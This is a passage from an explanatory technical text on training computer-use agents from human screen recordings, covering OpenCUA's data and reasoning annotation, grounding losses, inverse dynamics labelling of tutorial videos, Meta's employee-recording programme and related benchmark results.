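PyAutoGUI is a software library that moves the mouse and presses keys. The click's two coordinates are fractions of the screen's width and height, so a click at pixel (1152, 378) on a 1,920 by 1,080 screen becomes (0.600, 0.350). The model writes the coordinates token by token, like any other text, and the loss covers only the output for the current step. Apart from the images in the input, this is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Only the "Thought" doesn't come from the recording.

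### What the agent sees and how it acts

OpenCUA's models take only screenshots as input, but an agent can also receive the code of a web page or the accessibility tree. The accessibility tree is a list of the controls on the screen and exists mainly for screen readers.

| Input | What it gives the agent | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Page code | Exact text and structure | Exists only for web content, and its quality varies from site to site |
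| Accessibility tree | Names and positions of controls, in desktop programs too | Often leaves out controls or describes them badly |
| Screenshot | What the clerk saw | The agent has to read and locate everything itself |

In 2017, Tianlin Shi and colleagues introduced World of Bits, an early platform for training agents on web tasks. Its agent received an image of the page and the page's structure, and took basic actions such as clicking at a coordinate or pressing a key, according to *From Pixels to UI Actions* (2023). *User-Like Bots for Cognitive Automation* (2023) reports that the agent completed some tasks but scored well below people. Mind2Web, a 2023 dataset, contains human demonstrations of 2,350 tasks on websites, averaging 7.3 steps each. It includes the page code but no video of the screen.

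A language model can take page code as input directly because it is already text, but the code of real pages is messy, so researchers often clean it up first. Sager, Meyer and colleagues (2026) reviewed 87 agents in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* and criticised many of them for relying on unrealistically clean code. An agent trained on such code may fail on an ordinary website. The survey also found that the field is moving from text to images as input, and that behavioural cloning is becoming more common.

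Screenshots take up a lot of the model's input. In one OpenCUA experiment, giving the model three screenshots instead of one improved the results substantially, because an agent that sees only images needs an earlier one to tell what its last action changed. Going from three to five added about 3,000 tokens and barely improved the results.

The agent's actions can also take two forms. In *EntWorld* (2026), a test environment for business software, a program turns the page into a numbered list of elements, and the agent picks a number. If the agent answers "click element 14", the program looks up where that element is. In *UI-CUBE* (2025), another test of business tasks, the agent must give pixel coordinates. *OSWorld* (2024), the benchmark on which OpenCUA's developers ran most of their experiments, also uses ordinary mouse and keyboard actions.

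When the agent picks from a numbered list of buttons and fields, it can't miss a button by a few pixels, and clicks on different parts of the same button all become the same training label. However, the agent can only use what is on the list. Changing the 2 in "H2O" to a subscript, a task OpenCUA's models often failed, requires dragging the mouse across exactly one character, which the list wouldn't contain. Coordinates work anywhere on the screen, including on a drawing or a map, but the agent has to find the right place itself.

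Screen coordinates suit recordings of people because the log already contains them. To produce element numbers instead, the developer needs an accurate list of the elements on screen at the moment of each click. OpenCUA's recorder saves accessibility trees as well as video, and OpenCUA used the trees to make 189,000 extra examples of where things are on a screen.

### The AgentNet recordings

The recorder runs in the background on a person's own computer. After finishing a task, the person can review and edit the recording before submitting it with a written description of the goal. Wang and colleagues collected 22,625 such tasks in a dataset called AgentNet, with about 12,000 from Windows and about 5,000 each from macOS and Ubuntu, a version of Linux. The tasks cover more than 140 applications and 190 websites. The work took six months and cost about $32,000, or $1.40 per task, including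 the reasoning that a model added later.

The data reflects people's habits and equipment. Mac users scroll more and use more hotkeys than Windows users, who right-click more often. Wang and colleagues also point out that their demonstrators may not know the quickest way to do a task, in which case a model trained on their recordings would learn the slower way.

The demonstrations didn't have to be perfect. If the person being recorded opens the wrong menu, closes it and continues, the recording includes a state that a faultless demonstration would never reach, and the action that gets out of it. But the agent shouldn't learn to imitate the wrong click, so a model compares the screens before and after each step. Steps it flags as mistaken or redundant don't count towards the loss.

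A model trained directly on pairs of screens and actions from about 27,000 recordings, including some that aren't in the public dataset, completed only 4.4% of OSWorld's tasks. Adding more recordings of this kind brought little improvement.

### Reasoning added after the fact

Wang and colleagues concluded that the actions alone taught the model too little about planning, so they had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write the missing thoughts. For each step, Claude received the goal, the earlier actions, the action the person had taken, and the screenshot with the click marked in red, plus an enlarged view of the area around the click. It wrote first-person reasoning that reviews progress, considers possible next steps and ends with the recorded action.

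Each step has three versions. The shortest has a one-sentence description of the action, followed by the code. The middle version adds the reasoning before that description, and the longest adds a description of the screen before the reasoning. The developers trained the model on all three and normally had it write the middle version when it acted.

The following comparisons all use OSWorld and a model with 7 billion parameters:

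| Change | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| From 7,000 recordings to 27,000 | 9.8% | 18.5% |
| From short reasoning to long reasoning that looks for errors | 11.5% | 15.3% |
| From training on the middle version to training on all three | 13.1% | 18.5% |
| From writing only the action description to writing the reasoning too, with the same trained model | 16.9% | 18.5% |

The reasoning accounts for only part of the rise from 4.4% to 18.5%, because the full recipe also changed how the model received earlier steps and mixed in general training data. In the second row, which is a fairer test, the better reasoning added 3.8 percentage points.

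The last row suggests that much of the benefit comes from training on the reasoning, and less from writing it out during a task. A model trained on all three versions still completes 16.9% of tasks when it skips the reasoning. The 1.6-point difference is about six tasks and could easily be chance. Perhaps the added text helps mainly by explaining during training which parts of a screen matter.

More recordings helped even when they came from a different operating system. In the first row, the initial recordings were all from Ubuntu and most of the added ones were from Windows and macOS, yet success on Ubuntu tasks nearly doubled. In separate experiments averaged over three benchmarks, going from 3,000 to 14,000 Windows and macOS recordings improved the score by 125%, and going from 3,000 to 10,000 Ubuntu recordings improved it by 72%. All three results are close to a square-root rule, in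 which quadrupling the recordings roughly doubles the success rate. If that rule continued to hold, which can't be determined from so few measurements, raising the success rate from 18.5% to 74% would take about 430,000 recordings.

The largest OpenCUA model has 72 billion parameters. On OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the benchmark, it completed an average of 45.0% of tasks over three runs, with up to 100 steps per task. The model it started from completed 5.0%. OpenCUA's 7- and 32-billion-parameter models completed about 27% and 35%. Besides being larger, the 72-billion-parameter model trained on more human recordings and on 8,000 attempts by another AI agent, so its score doesn't measure what human demonstrations alone can teach.

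Some of the failures its developers observed fit the earlier account of cloning. The agents sometimes repeat an action that has no effect, and sometimes stop too early or carry on after finishing. Each recording contains only one example of stopping. On 100 held-out recordings, the 32-billion-parameter model chose the right action in 82% of steps that involved a screen position, but in only 56% of steps where it should have ended the task.

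### Whose reasons are they?

The added reasoning is Claude's guess at why a person acted. Claude was given the click before writing the reason, so it could always produce one that fitted the click.

Suppose the company files taxi journeys to the airport under "Travel" and all other taxi journeys under "Local transport". The clerk knows from a calendar where the taxi went, but the recording doesn't show the calendar. When the clerk chooses "Travel", the model writes that a taxi fare is a travel expense. When another clerk chooses "Local transport", it writes that a taxi is a local journey. Both reasons sound sensible, but the clerks chose the category based on the taxi's destination.

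If 60% of the recorded taxis went to the airport, an agent trained on these examples might write the first reason for 60% of new claims and the second for the rest, then almost always choose the matching category. It would make as many mistakes as a clone without reasoning, but it would guess when writing the reason instead of when choosing the category. The reason makes the choice look justified, so someone checking the claim could easily take it as evidence that the agent knew where the taxi went.

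The invented reason does less harm when everything relevant is on the screen. An empty amount field is a good reason to click on it, whether or not the clerk put that into words. OpenCUA's improved scores are evidence that much of the added reasoning is useful, but not that it matches what the people recorded were thinking.

An agent may mislead itself by reading its own earlier reasoning. When Wang and colleagues gave the model its earlier reasoning as well as its earlier actions, performance didn't improve. They suspect that false statements in the reasoning distracted it, and now keep only the short action descriptions in the history. The suspected effect resembles the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues described.

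Asking the clerk for the real reason would help with the taxi, but less with skills that people can't put into words.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Libra*, took more care to make the reasoning match the action. They started with 170,000 steps from public recordings and had a model write the reasoning. The model could propose a different action from the recorded one if it gave a good reason. They then filtered the steps in two ways. First, a different model predicted each action ten times, and they dropped the step if fewer than three predictions matched. Second, a model drew a box around the element that the text described, and they dropped the step if the recorded click fell outside the box. This left 81,000 steps.

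The second filter catches text that describes one button when the clerk clicked another. The first filter is riskier, because a step that another model rarely predicts may be a mistake, but it may also reflect knowledge or skill that the model lacks, and the model most needs to learn from those steps. Both filters check only that the reasoning, the action and the models agree with each other, so the wrong reason in the taxi example could pass both.

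Training on long reasoning can also make a model worse at finding elements on a screen. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on the same steps with and without reasoning, then tested whether it could find a named element. Training without reasoning lowered its accuracy slightly, while training with long reasoning lowered it substantially.

One likely cause is that few of the tokens are coordinates. An average step in their dataset has 210 tokens of reasoning. If the action takes another 40, of which ten are coordinates, the coordinates make up only 4% of the terms in the loss. Giving the coordinates a weight of 4 and the rest of the action a weight of 2 would raise their share of the total weight to 13%. Yang and colleagues use weights of this kind and mix in examples without reasoning.

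This is consistent with OpenCUA's results. Finding the Submit button in a test requires no planning, so reasoning can only hurt performance. Reasoning can help when the agent files an expense claim, because it must also work out when to press Submit.

### Finding the right place on the screen

Grounding means finding the place on the screen that an intended action refers to. A model may correctly choose to submit a claim but click Cancel instead. Each click in a human recording provides one example of grounding, but the screen may have dozens of other controls that nobody touched.

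For *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (2025), Feizi, Nayak and colleagues had annotators carry out more than 10,000 tasks in 87 desktop applications. The researchers took frames from the recordings that showed the screen just before an action that would change it, and the annotators drew a box around every visible element and named it. This produced 3.56 million boxes on 56,000 screenshots. *CUA-Suite* (2026) describes the larger collection of recordings that these screenshots come from.

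The average screenshot has 64 boxes, and the average box covers 0.13% of the image. On a screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, that is the area of a square about 52 pixels wide. Automatic methods that read page code or accessibility trees tend to miss small icons without text, which are common in desktop programs.

A language model then turned the labels into instructions. Some name the element ("Click 'Save'"), some describe its purpose ("Open a new tab"), and some give its position relative to something else. Feizi and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 700,000 of these instructions, each paired with a screenshot and the correct position. Across five benchmarks, the 3-billion-parameter model found the right element 66.4% of the time on average. The best earlier model of similar size that had also learned only from labelled examples averaged 54.3%.

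One of those benchmarks covers most of the same applications as the training data, and without it the lead shrinks from 12.1 percentage points to 5.4. Stronger evidence comes from training the same base model separately on 100,000 examples from each of five datasets. The human-labelled screens gave the best average, even without the overlapping benchmark. Careful labels can therefore make up for a smaller dataset, at least for finding elements in desktop software.

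Good grounding isn't enough to complete a task. An unmodified 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 7-billion-parameter OpenCUA model scored almost the same on a grounding test (46.5% and 45.7%), but with up to 100 steps, Qwen completed 3.9% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified and the OpenCUA model completed 23.1%. Poor grounding can also limit an otherwise capable model. OpenAI's o3 completed 23.0% of the tasks alone and 50.6% when Feizi and colleagues' small model found the on-screen positions for it.

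### One recorded click, many valid ones

A click anywhere on the Submit button submits the claim, but the recording contains only the point the demonstrator clicked. The ordinary loss trains the model to predict that exact point.

Suppose the clerk clicked near the button's right edge. Model A always clicks on the button, usually near its centre, and gives the recorded point a probability of only 0.0001. Model B gives the recorded point a probability of 0.01 and otherwise clicks on Cancel. A's loss on this example is 9.2 and B's is 4.6, so training favours B even though it cancels the claim 99% of the time.

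With enough recordings of the same button, the problem would disappear, because the policy with the lowest loss would spread its clicks over the button as the clerks did. But a model may see a particular screen only once. Writing coordinates as text makes it harder to learn from a single recording, because the loss doesn't measure how far the predicted position is from the recorded one. If the recorded value is 0.600, the loss counts both 0.599 and 0.100 as wrong.

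The simplest remedy is to replace the recorded point with the centre of the element, which makes the labels consistent. *AutoGUIWorld* (2026), a method that generates training screens with an image model, labels its clicks this way. But the loss still penalises correct clicks that are off-centre.

*GUI-Actor* (2025) drops the coordinates altogether. It divides the screenshot into small patches, and the model assigns a probability to each one. Every patch that overlaps the correct element counts as right. If there are K such patches, each has a target probability of 1/K, and the loss is:

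L = Σ (1/K) · log( (1/K) / aᵢ )

Here aᵢ is the model's probability for patch i, and the sum runs over the K correct patches. If Submit covers four patches and the model gives each of them 0.25, the loss is zero.

This loss still penalises some good clicks. A model that assigns a probability of 0.97 to one correct patch and 0.01 to each of the other three would always hit the button, but its loss is 2.08. A model that assigns 0.1 to each of the four correct patches and 0.6 to a patch on Cancel has a lower loss, 0.92, even though its most likely click is on Cancel. Summing the probabilities of the correct patches before taking the logarithm would avoid this.

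On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests grounding on large screens from professional software, a 7-billion-parameter version of GUI-Actor found 40.7% of the elements. A model trained on the same data that wrote single points as text found 15.6%, and one that wrote the corners of the box found 13.8%. Since learning from the whole box didn't help the model that wrote coordinates, much of GUI-Actor's improvement probably came from choosing among parts of the image instead of writing numbers. On an easier test, the gap between GUI-Actor and the model that wrote points was only 3.2 percentage points.

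Marking the whole button as correct doesn't help when the valid actions are different in kind. The clerk could have reached the amount field with the Tab key, or chosen the category before entering the amount. Yang and colleagues show how this weakens the link between matching a recording and completing a task. Let M be the average probability that the agent takes the recorded action, and η the average probability that it takes a valid action that nobody recorded. Let T be the horizon and C the largest factor by which the agent visits any state more often than the demonstrators did. If the agent reaches only states that occur in the recordings, and a task fails only when the agent takes at least one invalid action, then:

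P(success) ≥ 1 − T · C · (1 − M − η)

Suppose two agents both match the recording 80% of the time on a ten-step task, with C equal to 1. The first agent has η = 0.19, meaning nearly all its other choices are valid, and the formula guarantees that it succeeds at least 90% of the time. The second has η = 0.05, which is too low for the formula to guarantee any success rate above zero. A test that only counts matches gives both agents the same score. Using matches as the reward in reinforcement learning does more direct harm because it discourages valid alternatives.

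Researchers have loosened their tests in several ways. For the 100 held-out recordings, Wang and colleagues had people list several acceptable actions at each step, and the resulting scores correlated with success on real tasks. When scoring grounding on phones, *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (2026) accepts a position within 14% of the screen's width, or about 150 pixels on a screen 1,080 pixels wide. That margin could easily include the button next to the right one. The paper counts a whole step as correct only if the click falls inside the element's box.

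*ElderBench* (2026), a test of phone agents for older adults, collects several people's recordings of each task and joins them wherever they reach the same screen, so the agent can start on one person's route and finish on another's. It still fails the test if it takes a valid route that nobody recorded, such as saving the expense claim as a draft and submitting it from the list of drafts. To find out whether such a route works, a developer has to run the agent in the real software and check whether the claim arrived.

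## Where recordings of computer use come from

Before a developer can filter a demonstration or add reasoning to it, someone has to carry out the task. Developers hire people for this, work out what people did in online videos, record employees at work, or have another model supply some of the actions.

| Source | Cost | Coverage | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired demonstrators | High, because the developer pays for every minute | Whatever the developer asks for | Tasks that are shorter and tidier than real work |
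| Online video | Low per hour, once a model can label the actions | Many programs, mostly ones that people make tutorials about | Missing actions and wrong details |
| Employees at work | Low in money, high in privacy and trust | Real work, including internal software | No stated goal, and private data mixed in |
| Models | Mostly computing time | Software that the model can already use | The model's own mistakes |

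### Hired demonstrators

*CUA-Suite*, the collection that Feizi and colleagues' labelled screenshots come from, covers desktop programs such as the 3D modeller Blender and the office package LibreOffice. The annotators designed their own tasks based on what they would do in a real job, from renaming a folder to running a simulation. As they worked, software recorded the screen at 30 frames per second and logged each click, scroll and keystroke to the millisecond.

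The roughly 10,000 recordings total about 55 hours, or 20 seconds per task. A person who finishes in 20 seconds knows the goal and how to reach it from the start, and already has everything they need. In a staged version of the taxi claim, the instruction includes the amount and the category, and the clerk fills in the form. In real life, the clerk might search three months of email for the receipt, notice that the fare is in Swiss francs, ask the traveller where the taxi went and finish the claim the next morning. Staged tasks therefore give a model many examples of filling in forms but few of finding the information to enter.

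Staging also limits the choice of software. CUA-Suite uses only open-source programs, such as LibreOffice instead of Microsoft Office, so that anyone can share the recordings. Staged recordings also can't include a company's own expense system.

The choice of software matters because skill in one program doesn't reliably carry over to another. *CUA-Suite* tested OpenCUA's 32-billion-parameter model on 256 of the tasks. The share of clicks that landed within 50 pixels of the demonstrator's ranged from 3.6% to 73.3% across programs. It was lowest in creative tools and highest in programs that resemble web pages. A click can land some distance from the demonstrator's and still hit the right button, so people also checked 576 of the model's steps. The model chose the right kind of action in 86% of them, but found the right place in only 52% of the steps that needed one.

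Covering more programs this way is slow and expensive. Recording a million tasks at the pace and cost per task of AgentNet, OpenCUA's dataset, would take 22 years and $1.4 million.

The sizes of such datasets are hard to compare. CUA-Suite has 6 million video frames, while the largest earlier open dataset has 2 million screenshots. But neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, and AgentNet has more than twice as many tasks as CUA-Suite. Continuous video also shows what happens between actions, such as how the pointer slows down near a small button. *CUA-Suite* does not test whether training on video produces better agents than training on screenshots.

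### Inferring an action from its result

Online videos show far more computer use than any developer could pay for, but they don't include a log of the actions. An inverse dynamics model infers each action from the screens before and after it.

This is easier than choosing an action, because the second screen shows the result. Suppose the clerk has just opened the category menu, where 60% of clerks choose "Travel", 30% "Local transport" and 10% "Meals". A policy given only the open menu can do no better than choose "Travel", which matches the clerk 60% of the time. An inverse dynamics model is also given the next screen, where the field reads "Travel", so it can identify the clerk's choice without any information about where the taxi went.

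Bayes' rule makes the difference precise. Write s for the state before the action and s′ for the state after it:

P(a | s, s′) = P(s′ | s, a) · π(a | s) / Σ_b P(s′ | s, b) · π(b | s)

Here π is the clerks' policy, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads to the second screen. Choosing "Travel" leads to that screen with probability 1, and the other two choices never do. The formula therefore gives 0.6/0.6 = 1, and the clerks' preferences cancel out.

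The model still has to learn how screens respond to actions, but they respond similarly in most programs. After a click on a menu item, the menu closes and the item appears in the field, whether the menu lists expense categories or fonts. A fairly small set of labelled examples can therefore be enough, whereas a policy has to learn what to do in each program and task.

The inference becomes uncertain when different actions lead to the same screen. A clerk can also choose "Travel" by pressing T and then Enter. If 80% of clerks who choose it use the mouse and 20% use the keyboard, the formula gives the same probabilities, and a model that outputs the most likely action will label every keyboard selection as a click. If the video shows the pointer, its position may help distinguish the two.

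Other actions have no visible effect until later. Copying text changes nothing on the screen until the person pastes it, perhaps minutes afterwards. An inverse dynamics model can identify such actions by looking further ahead in the video, which an agent in the middle of a task can't do.

The use of this method on large collections of video began with OpenAI's 2022 work on Minecraft, a game in which players dig for materials and build things. Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* credits that project, Video PreTraining, as the first to apply the idea at scale, after earlier researchers had tried it in simulated environments. The procedure has four steps:

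1. Contractors do tasks while a program records the screen and logs their actions.
2. Supervised learning trains the inverse dynamics model to predict each logged action from the surrounding frames. The loss is −log P(a | s, s′), which is the behavioural cloning loss with the next state added to the input.
3. The inverse dynamics model labels a much larger collection of videos that have no logs.
4. Behavioural cloning trains a policy on the labelled videos, using only the frames before each action.

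The policy trained in step 4 has all the difficulties that the inverse dynamics model avoids. It has to choose the category before the field is filled in, and if the video never showed the calendar, the policy has to guess.

### 39,000 tutorials

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *VideoAgentTrek*, used this method to train a computer-use agent on YouTube tutorials. They started with searches such as "Excel tutorial" and added a whole channel whenever at least 80% of a sample of its videos was suitable. This produced 55,000 videos, or about 10,000 hours. They then used a small model that detects mouse pointers to remove slides and shots of the presenter, which left 7,377 hours.

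The inverse dynamics model has two parts, each a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on recordings from OpenCUA. The first part, trained on 154 hours of video, finds each action in a ten-second clip and gives its type, start and end. The second part identifies details such as where a click landed or what the person typed.

GPT-5 then wrote a reason for each step, using the screens before and after it and a transcript of what the presenter said around that time. These reasons have a better basis than the ones Claude wrote for OpenCUA, because people teaching others to use a program often explain why they click on something.

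The procedure produced 1.52 million steps from 39,000 videos. Lu and colleagues tested the first part, which finds actions, on 23 hours of recordings that had logs. They tested the second part by having people check 500 of its predictions on YouTube videos.

| Action | Real actions found | Detections that were real | Details judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 76% | 88% | 71% |
| Scroll | 80% | 93% | 74% |
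| Typing | 64% | 89% | 67% |
| Drag | 52% | 78% | 37% |
| Key press | 8% | 40% | 36% |
| All | 70% | 88% | 66% |

If both sets of results hold for the same videos, a little under half of the actions in a tutorial end up in the training data with a correct label.

The missing actions also distort the data that remains. Suppose presenters start half their searches by pressing Enter and the other half by clicking a button. Out of 100 of each, the first part finds 8 key presses and 76 clicks, so Enter falls from 50% of the searches to under 10% of those recorded. This is harmless when the button works just as well. But in a command-line window, where only Enter runs a command, the training data would mostly show someone typing a command and the result appearing without a key press. A clone could learn to type the command and then wait for the result without pressing Enter.

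Labelling more videos doesn't correct this, because the model makes the same mistakes in all of them. A model that can hardly detect key presses will miss most of them in every video, whereas a contractor who forgets to log a key press causes an isolated error.

Even so, training on the videos helped. The starting model completed 4.5% of the tasks in OSWorld. Fine-tuning on human recordings alone raised this to 9.3% on OSWorld-Verified, and training on the videos first raised it to 15.8%, or about 58 tasks instead of 34. With half of the video data, the model reached 13.3%. Lu and colleagues put the clean recordings last to correct some of what the model had learned from bad labels.

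The model trained on video scored 15.8% with a limit of 50 steps and 14.1% with a limit of 20, while the model without video training scored 9.3% under both limits. Lu and colleagues attribute the difference to the length of the tutorials, which average 39 steps. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tutorials, because the model that learned from video also had about four times as much training, and its first stage included some examples of finding elements on a screen.

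### The same videos with better labels

Song, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Watch and Learn*, trained an inverse dynamics model without any contractors. A program visited web pages, clicked, scrolled and typed, and saved the screen before and after each action. This gave more than 600,000 examples, and their labels were exact because the program had chosen the actions itself. The actions were mostly aimless, but that doesn't matter for learning how screens respond to clicks.

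On 600 held-out examples, the model got both the type of action and its details right 91.7% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose Google model, scored 70.5%. TongUI, an earlier labelling method that relies on the existing computer-use agent UI-TARS-1.5, scored 72.3%. These examples came from the same automated browsing as the training data, so accuracy on YouTube videos of desktop programs may well be lower. For the same reason, the 91.7% isn't comparable with the 66% that Lu and colleagues measured.

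Song and colleagues then labelled 53,125 tutorials about 69 applications, producing one trajectory per video. To find out how much the labels matter, they also labelled the same videos with TongUI and fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on each version. On OSWorld-Verified, the models completed the following shares of tasks:

| Training | Qwen 2.5-VL | UI-TARS-1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9% | 27.3% |
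| Videos with TongUI's labels | 5.4% | 23.8% |
| Videos with the new labels | 13.0% | 31.1% |

TongUI's less accurate labels helped the model that could hardly use a computer but harmed UI-TARS, which already could. UI-TARS was in effect learning from its own guesses about what the presenters had done, so it learned little new from the videos, and the wrong guesses made it worse. On a benchmark of Windows tasks, TongUI's labels lowered its score from 18.1% to 12.9%, while the new labels raised it to 24.0%.

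### Eleven million hours

In 2026, the company Standard Intelligence applied the method to a far larger collection. It trained an inverse dynamics model on 40,000 hours of recordings that contractors had labelled, then used the model to label 11 million hours of screen video. The company trained an agent called FDM-1 on part of this collection.

Unlike OpenCUA's models, FDM-1 takes in continuous video and predicts key presses and small mouse movements, with no written reasoning in between. At 30 frames per second, a 20-second task involves about 600 predictions, whereas OpenCUA's software would record a handful of actions. The model also needs a long memory, so Standard Intelligence developed a way to compress about 100 minutes of video into a million tokens.

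The inverse dynamics model labels the easiest actions in a video first, then uses those labels to help identify the harder ones. According to Standard Intelligence, an earlier version trained with a more conventional loss made typing errors extremely often.

The company also compared agents trained on the two kinds of label. The automatic labels gave better results on tests of mouse control, probably because they covered much more video. On typing and understanding text, the agent improved more slowly with automatic labels than with the contractors', which the company attributes to errors by the inverse dynamics model. This fits Lu and colleagues' results, where key presses were the hardest actions to detect. Because the company used its own tests, we can't tell how FDM-1 compares with the agents above.

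Even 11 million hours of video can leave out a lot of ordinary office work, because people publish recordings that they want others to see. Hardly anyone uploads a video of themselves processing real expense claims in their employer's accounting system. In Lu and colleagues' collection, 36% of the videos were about operating systems and only 16% about office tasks. A presenter can also plan the demonstration, use invented data and cut out the mistakes.

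### Recording employees at Meta

An employer can record that kind of work directly. *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (Reuters, April 2026) described internal memos to staff about new software on the computers of Meta's US employees. The software would log mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes to help build agents that can do work tasks on their own. Roytburg (2026) reported in Fortune that it would also take some screenshots.

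Meta called the programme the Model Capability Initiative and said that "our models need real examples of how people actually use" computers. It also said that it had safeguards for sensitive content and would not use the data in performance reviews. EMARKETER's *Meta turns employee behavioral data into a competitive AI resource* reports, citing Business Insider, that employees could not opt out. Reuters reported that Meta was planning to lay off 10% of its staff worldwide, so some of the employees asked to demonstrate their work had reason to fear for their jobs.

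Recordings like these have large advantages for developers. The log gives the exact actions, so developers don't need an inverse dynamics model. The tasks are real, and the quantity could be enormous. If 10,000 employees each used a computer for five hours, they would produce 50,000 hours of recordings in one day, more than all the contractor recordings behind FDM-1.

A recording of an employee's working day doesn't come with instructions. A hired demonstrator submits a description of the goal with the recording, whereas an employee's log may show twenty minutes of switching between email, a spreadsheet and a chat window. A person or a model has to decide where each task begins and ends, and what the employee was trying to do. If the inferred goal is wrong, the training data pairs a correct series of actions with the wrong instruction. The log also leaves out phone calls and conversations,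 so the clone can't learn why the employee changed a figure after one of them.

Staff objected to the programme, and more than 1,500 people signed a petition against it. In early June, Meta told employees they could pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*, citing a BBC story). Hale (2026), in *'We have heard your concerns'*, thought the company was unlikely to grant every request for a permanent exemption.

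Pausing the recording protects privacy, but it can also bias the data. Employees are most likely to pause when dealing with salaries, complaints or medical leave, so an agent trained on the rest would have few examples of the work that needs the most care.

Meta paused the programme on 22 June because the data it had collected was visible to the whole company, according to Washenko's *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* (2026). The next day, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Meta investigates security concerns of internal mouse-tracking tech used to track employees* that the company had begun an investigation and had not said how long the pause would last. In September, Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) described the programme as suspended.

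The leak was serious because the recordings showed real work, which was also what made them attractive. They can contain passwords and details about real customers and colleagues, whereas a staged demonstration can use an invented customer. A keystroke log can capture a password even when the screen shows only dots. Removing such details before training is difficult because they can appear in any program, and if too much is removed, the agent can no longer see why the clerk took each action.

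### A model that suggests other actions

A model can produce demonstrations without using anyone's private data, but it makes mistakes. In *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use*, He, Jin and Liu (2025) reduced this problem by training their agent, PC Agent-E, on a small number of human recordings combined with a much larger number of actions suggested by Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

He and colleagues had two people record 312 tasks on Windows computers in a single day, at about three minutes per task. Claude then wrote the reasoning behind each step, which the recordings lacked. The researchers also gave Claude the screenshot, instruction and history that the person had at each step, and collected nine suggestions for the next action, each with its own reasoning. They added these to the person's action. The suggested actions were never carried out, so each new set of suggestions started from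 the screen the person had reached.

For the taxi claim, the clerk might first click on the amount field. Claude might suggest the same click several times, but also suggest opening the category menu first or pressing Tab to reach the field. All of these are valid, so the student model learns several ways to begin. This reduces the problem that a recording contains only one of many acceptable actions.

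He and colleagues fine-tuned a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on the resulting 27,000 examples. They tested it on WindowsAgentArena-V2, a set of 141 tasks they had adapted from an earlier benchmark.

| Model or training | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Qwen before fine-tuning | 14.9% |
| Qwen trained on the 312 human recordings | 17.2% |
| Qwen trained on 3,120 full attempts by Claude | 26.2% |
| Qwen trained on the human recordings with Claude's suggestions | 36.0% |
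| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 32.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 35.4% |

The student's score rose from 14.9% to 36.0%, a relative improvement of 141%, and is 10% higher than Claude's without extended thinking. Training on the human recordings alone helped the student complete only about three more tasks. The recordings were much more useful as a source of states from which to prompt Claude for actions.

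Collecting the suggestions was also quick, taking three hours compared with about 900 for the full attempts on the same hardware. The full attempts took longer because Claude had to operate real software and wait for each result. The screenshots for the suggestions already existed, so Claude could work on many of them at once.

### How a student can pass its source

He et al. attribute the result to errors compounding over Claude's full attempts. If Claude chose a good action 90% of the time and never recovered from a bad one, only 39% of its attempts would reach the tenth step without a mistake. If each suggestion instead started from a point in a person's recording, Claude's earlier mistakes would not carry over, and 90% of its suggestions would still be good at step ten.

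This explains why the suggestions make better training data than the full attempts, but not why the student should do better than Claude. A student that copied Claude perfectly would also choose a good action 90% of the time, so it would only match Claude.

It could do this the same way chess networks outplayed the people they learned from, provided that Claude's bad suggestions are scattered. The person's action also adds one reliable example at each step. He et al. didn't test this explanation separately.

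A simpler explanation is that the student was trained on thousands of Windows examples in the test's exact format, whereas Claude had to follow that format from a prompt. The format also gave both models only the latest screenshot, which may have suited Claude less well than its usual way of working.

The lead over Claude is also small, at five tasks out of 141, and extended thinking reduces it to one. The lead of nearly ten percentage points over training on Claude's full attempts is better evidence that the method works. But that training used all 3,120 attempts, many of which had presumably failed, and keeping only the successful ones might have narrowed the gap.

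The suggestions mainly improved the student's planning. When He and colleagues examined tasks that only the trained model could do, they found that it checked and corrected its own work more, but showed no clear gain in knowledge of the software or in clicking accurately. A 7-billion-parameter student may have gained so little from the same data, going from 5.0% to 6.4%, because it still lacked the knowledge and accuracy to carry out a better plan.

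The length of the recordings also remained a limitation, since more than 90% of them had at most 15 steps. Allowing the student 30 steps per attempt instead of 15 raised its score from 26.9% to 36.0%, but with 50 steps it scored only 31.4%. He and colleagues found that the student often failed to detect that it had finished a task and went on to undo its own work.

Claude also couldn't teach the student to use software it couldn't use itself. Claude completed one of the 42 LibreOffice tasks, and the student completed two.

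## How well cloned interface agents work, and what reinforcement learning adds

Reinforcement learning can train an agent to outperform its demonstrators, and most developers combine it with cloning. Measuring what cloning contributes therefore requires experiments that leave out one of the two methods.

### WebGPT: a clone and a judge

In an early experiment of this kind at OpenAI, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021, *WebGPT*) recorded people answering questions with a text-only web browser. Most of the questions came from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five. The browser had ten commands, such as searching, following a link, quoting a passage and ending the search. At each step the model received a written summary of the question, the current page and a few other details, and it had no other memory of its earlier actions.

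The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 6,000 of these demonstrations. Contractors then compared pairs of the models' answers, and the researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. For each new question, the largest clone wrote 64 answers and the reward model picked one.

Raters preferred the selected answers to the demonstrators' own answers 56% of the time. They also preferred the selected answers to the clone's single answers 68% of the time, so much of the success came from selection. One can estimate how the clone would have done without it by using the rating formula on which the reward model is based:

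P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

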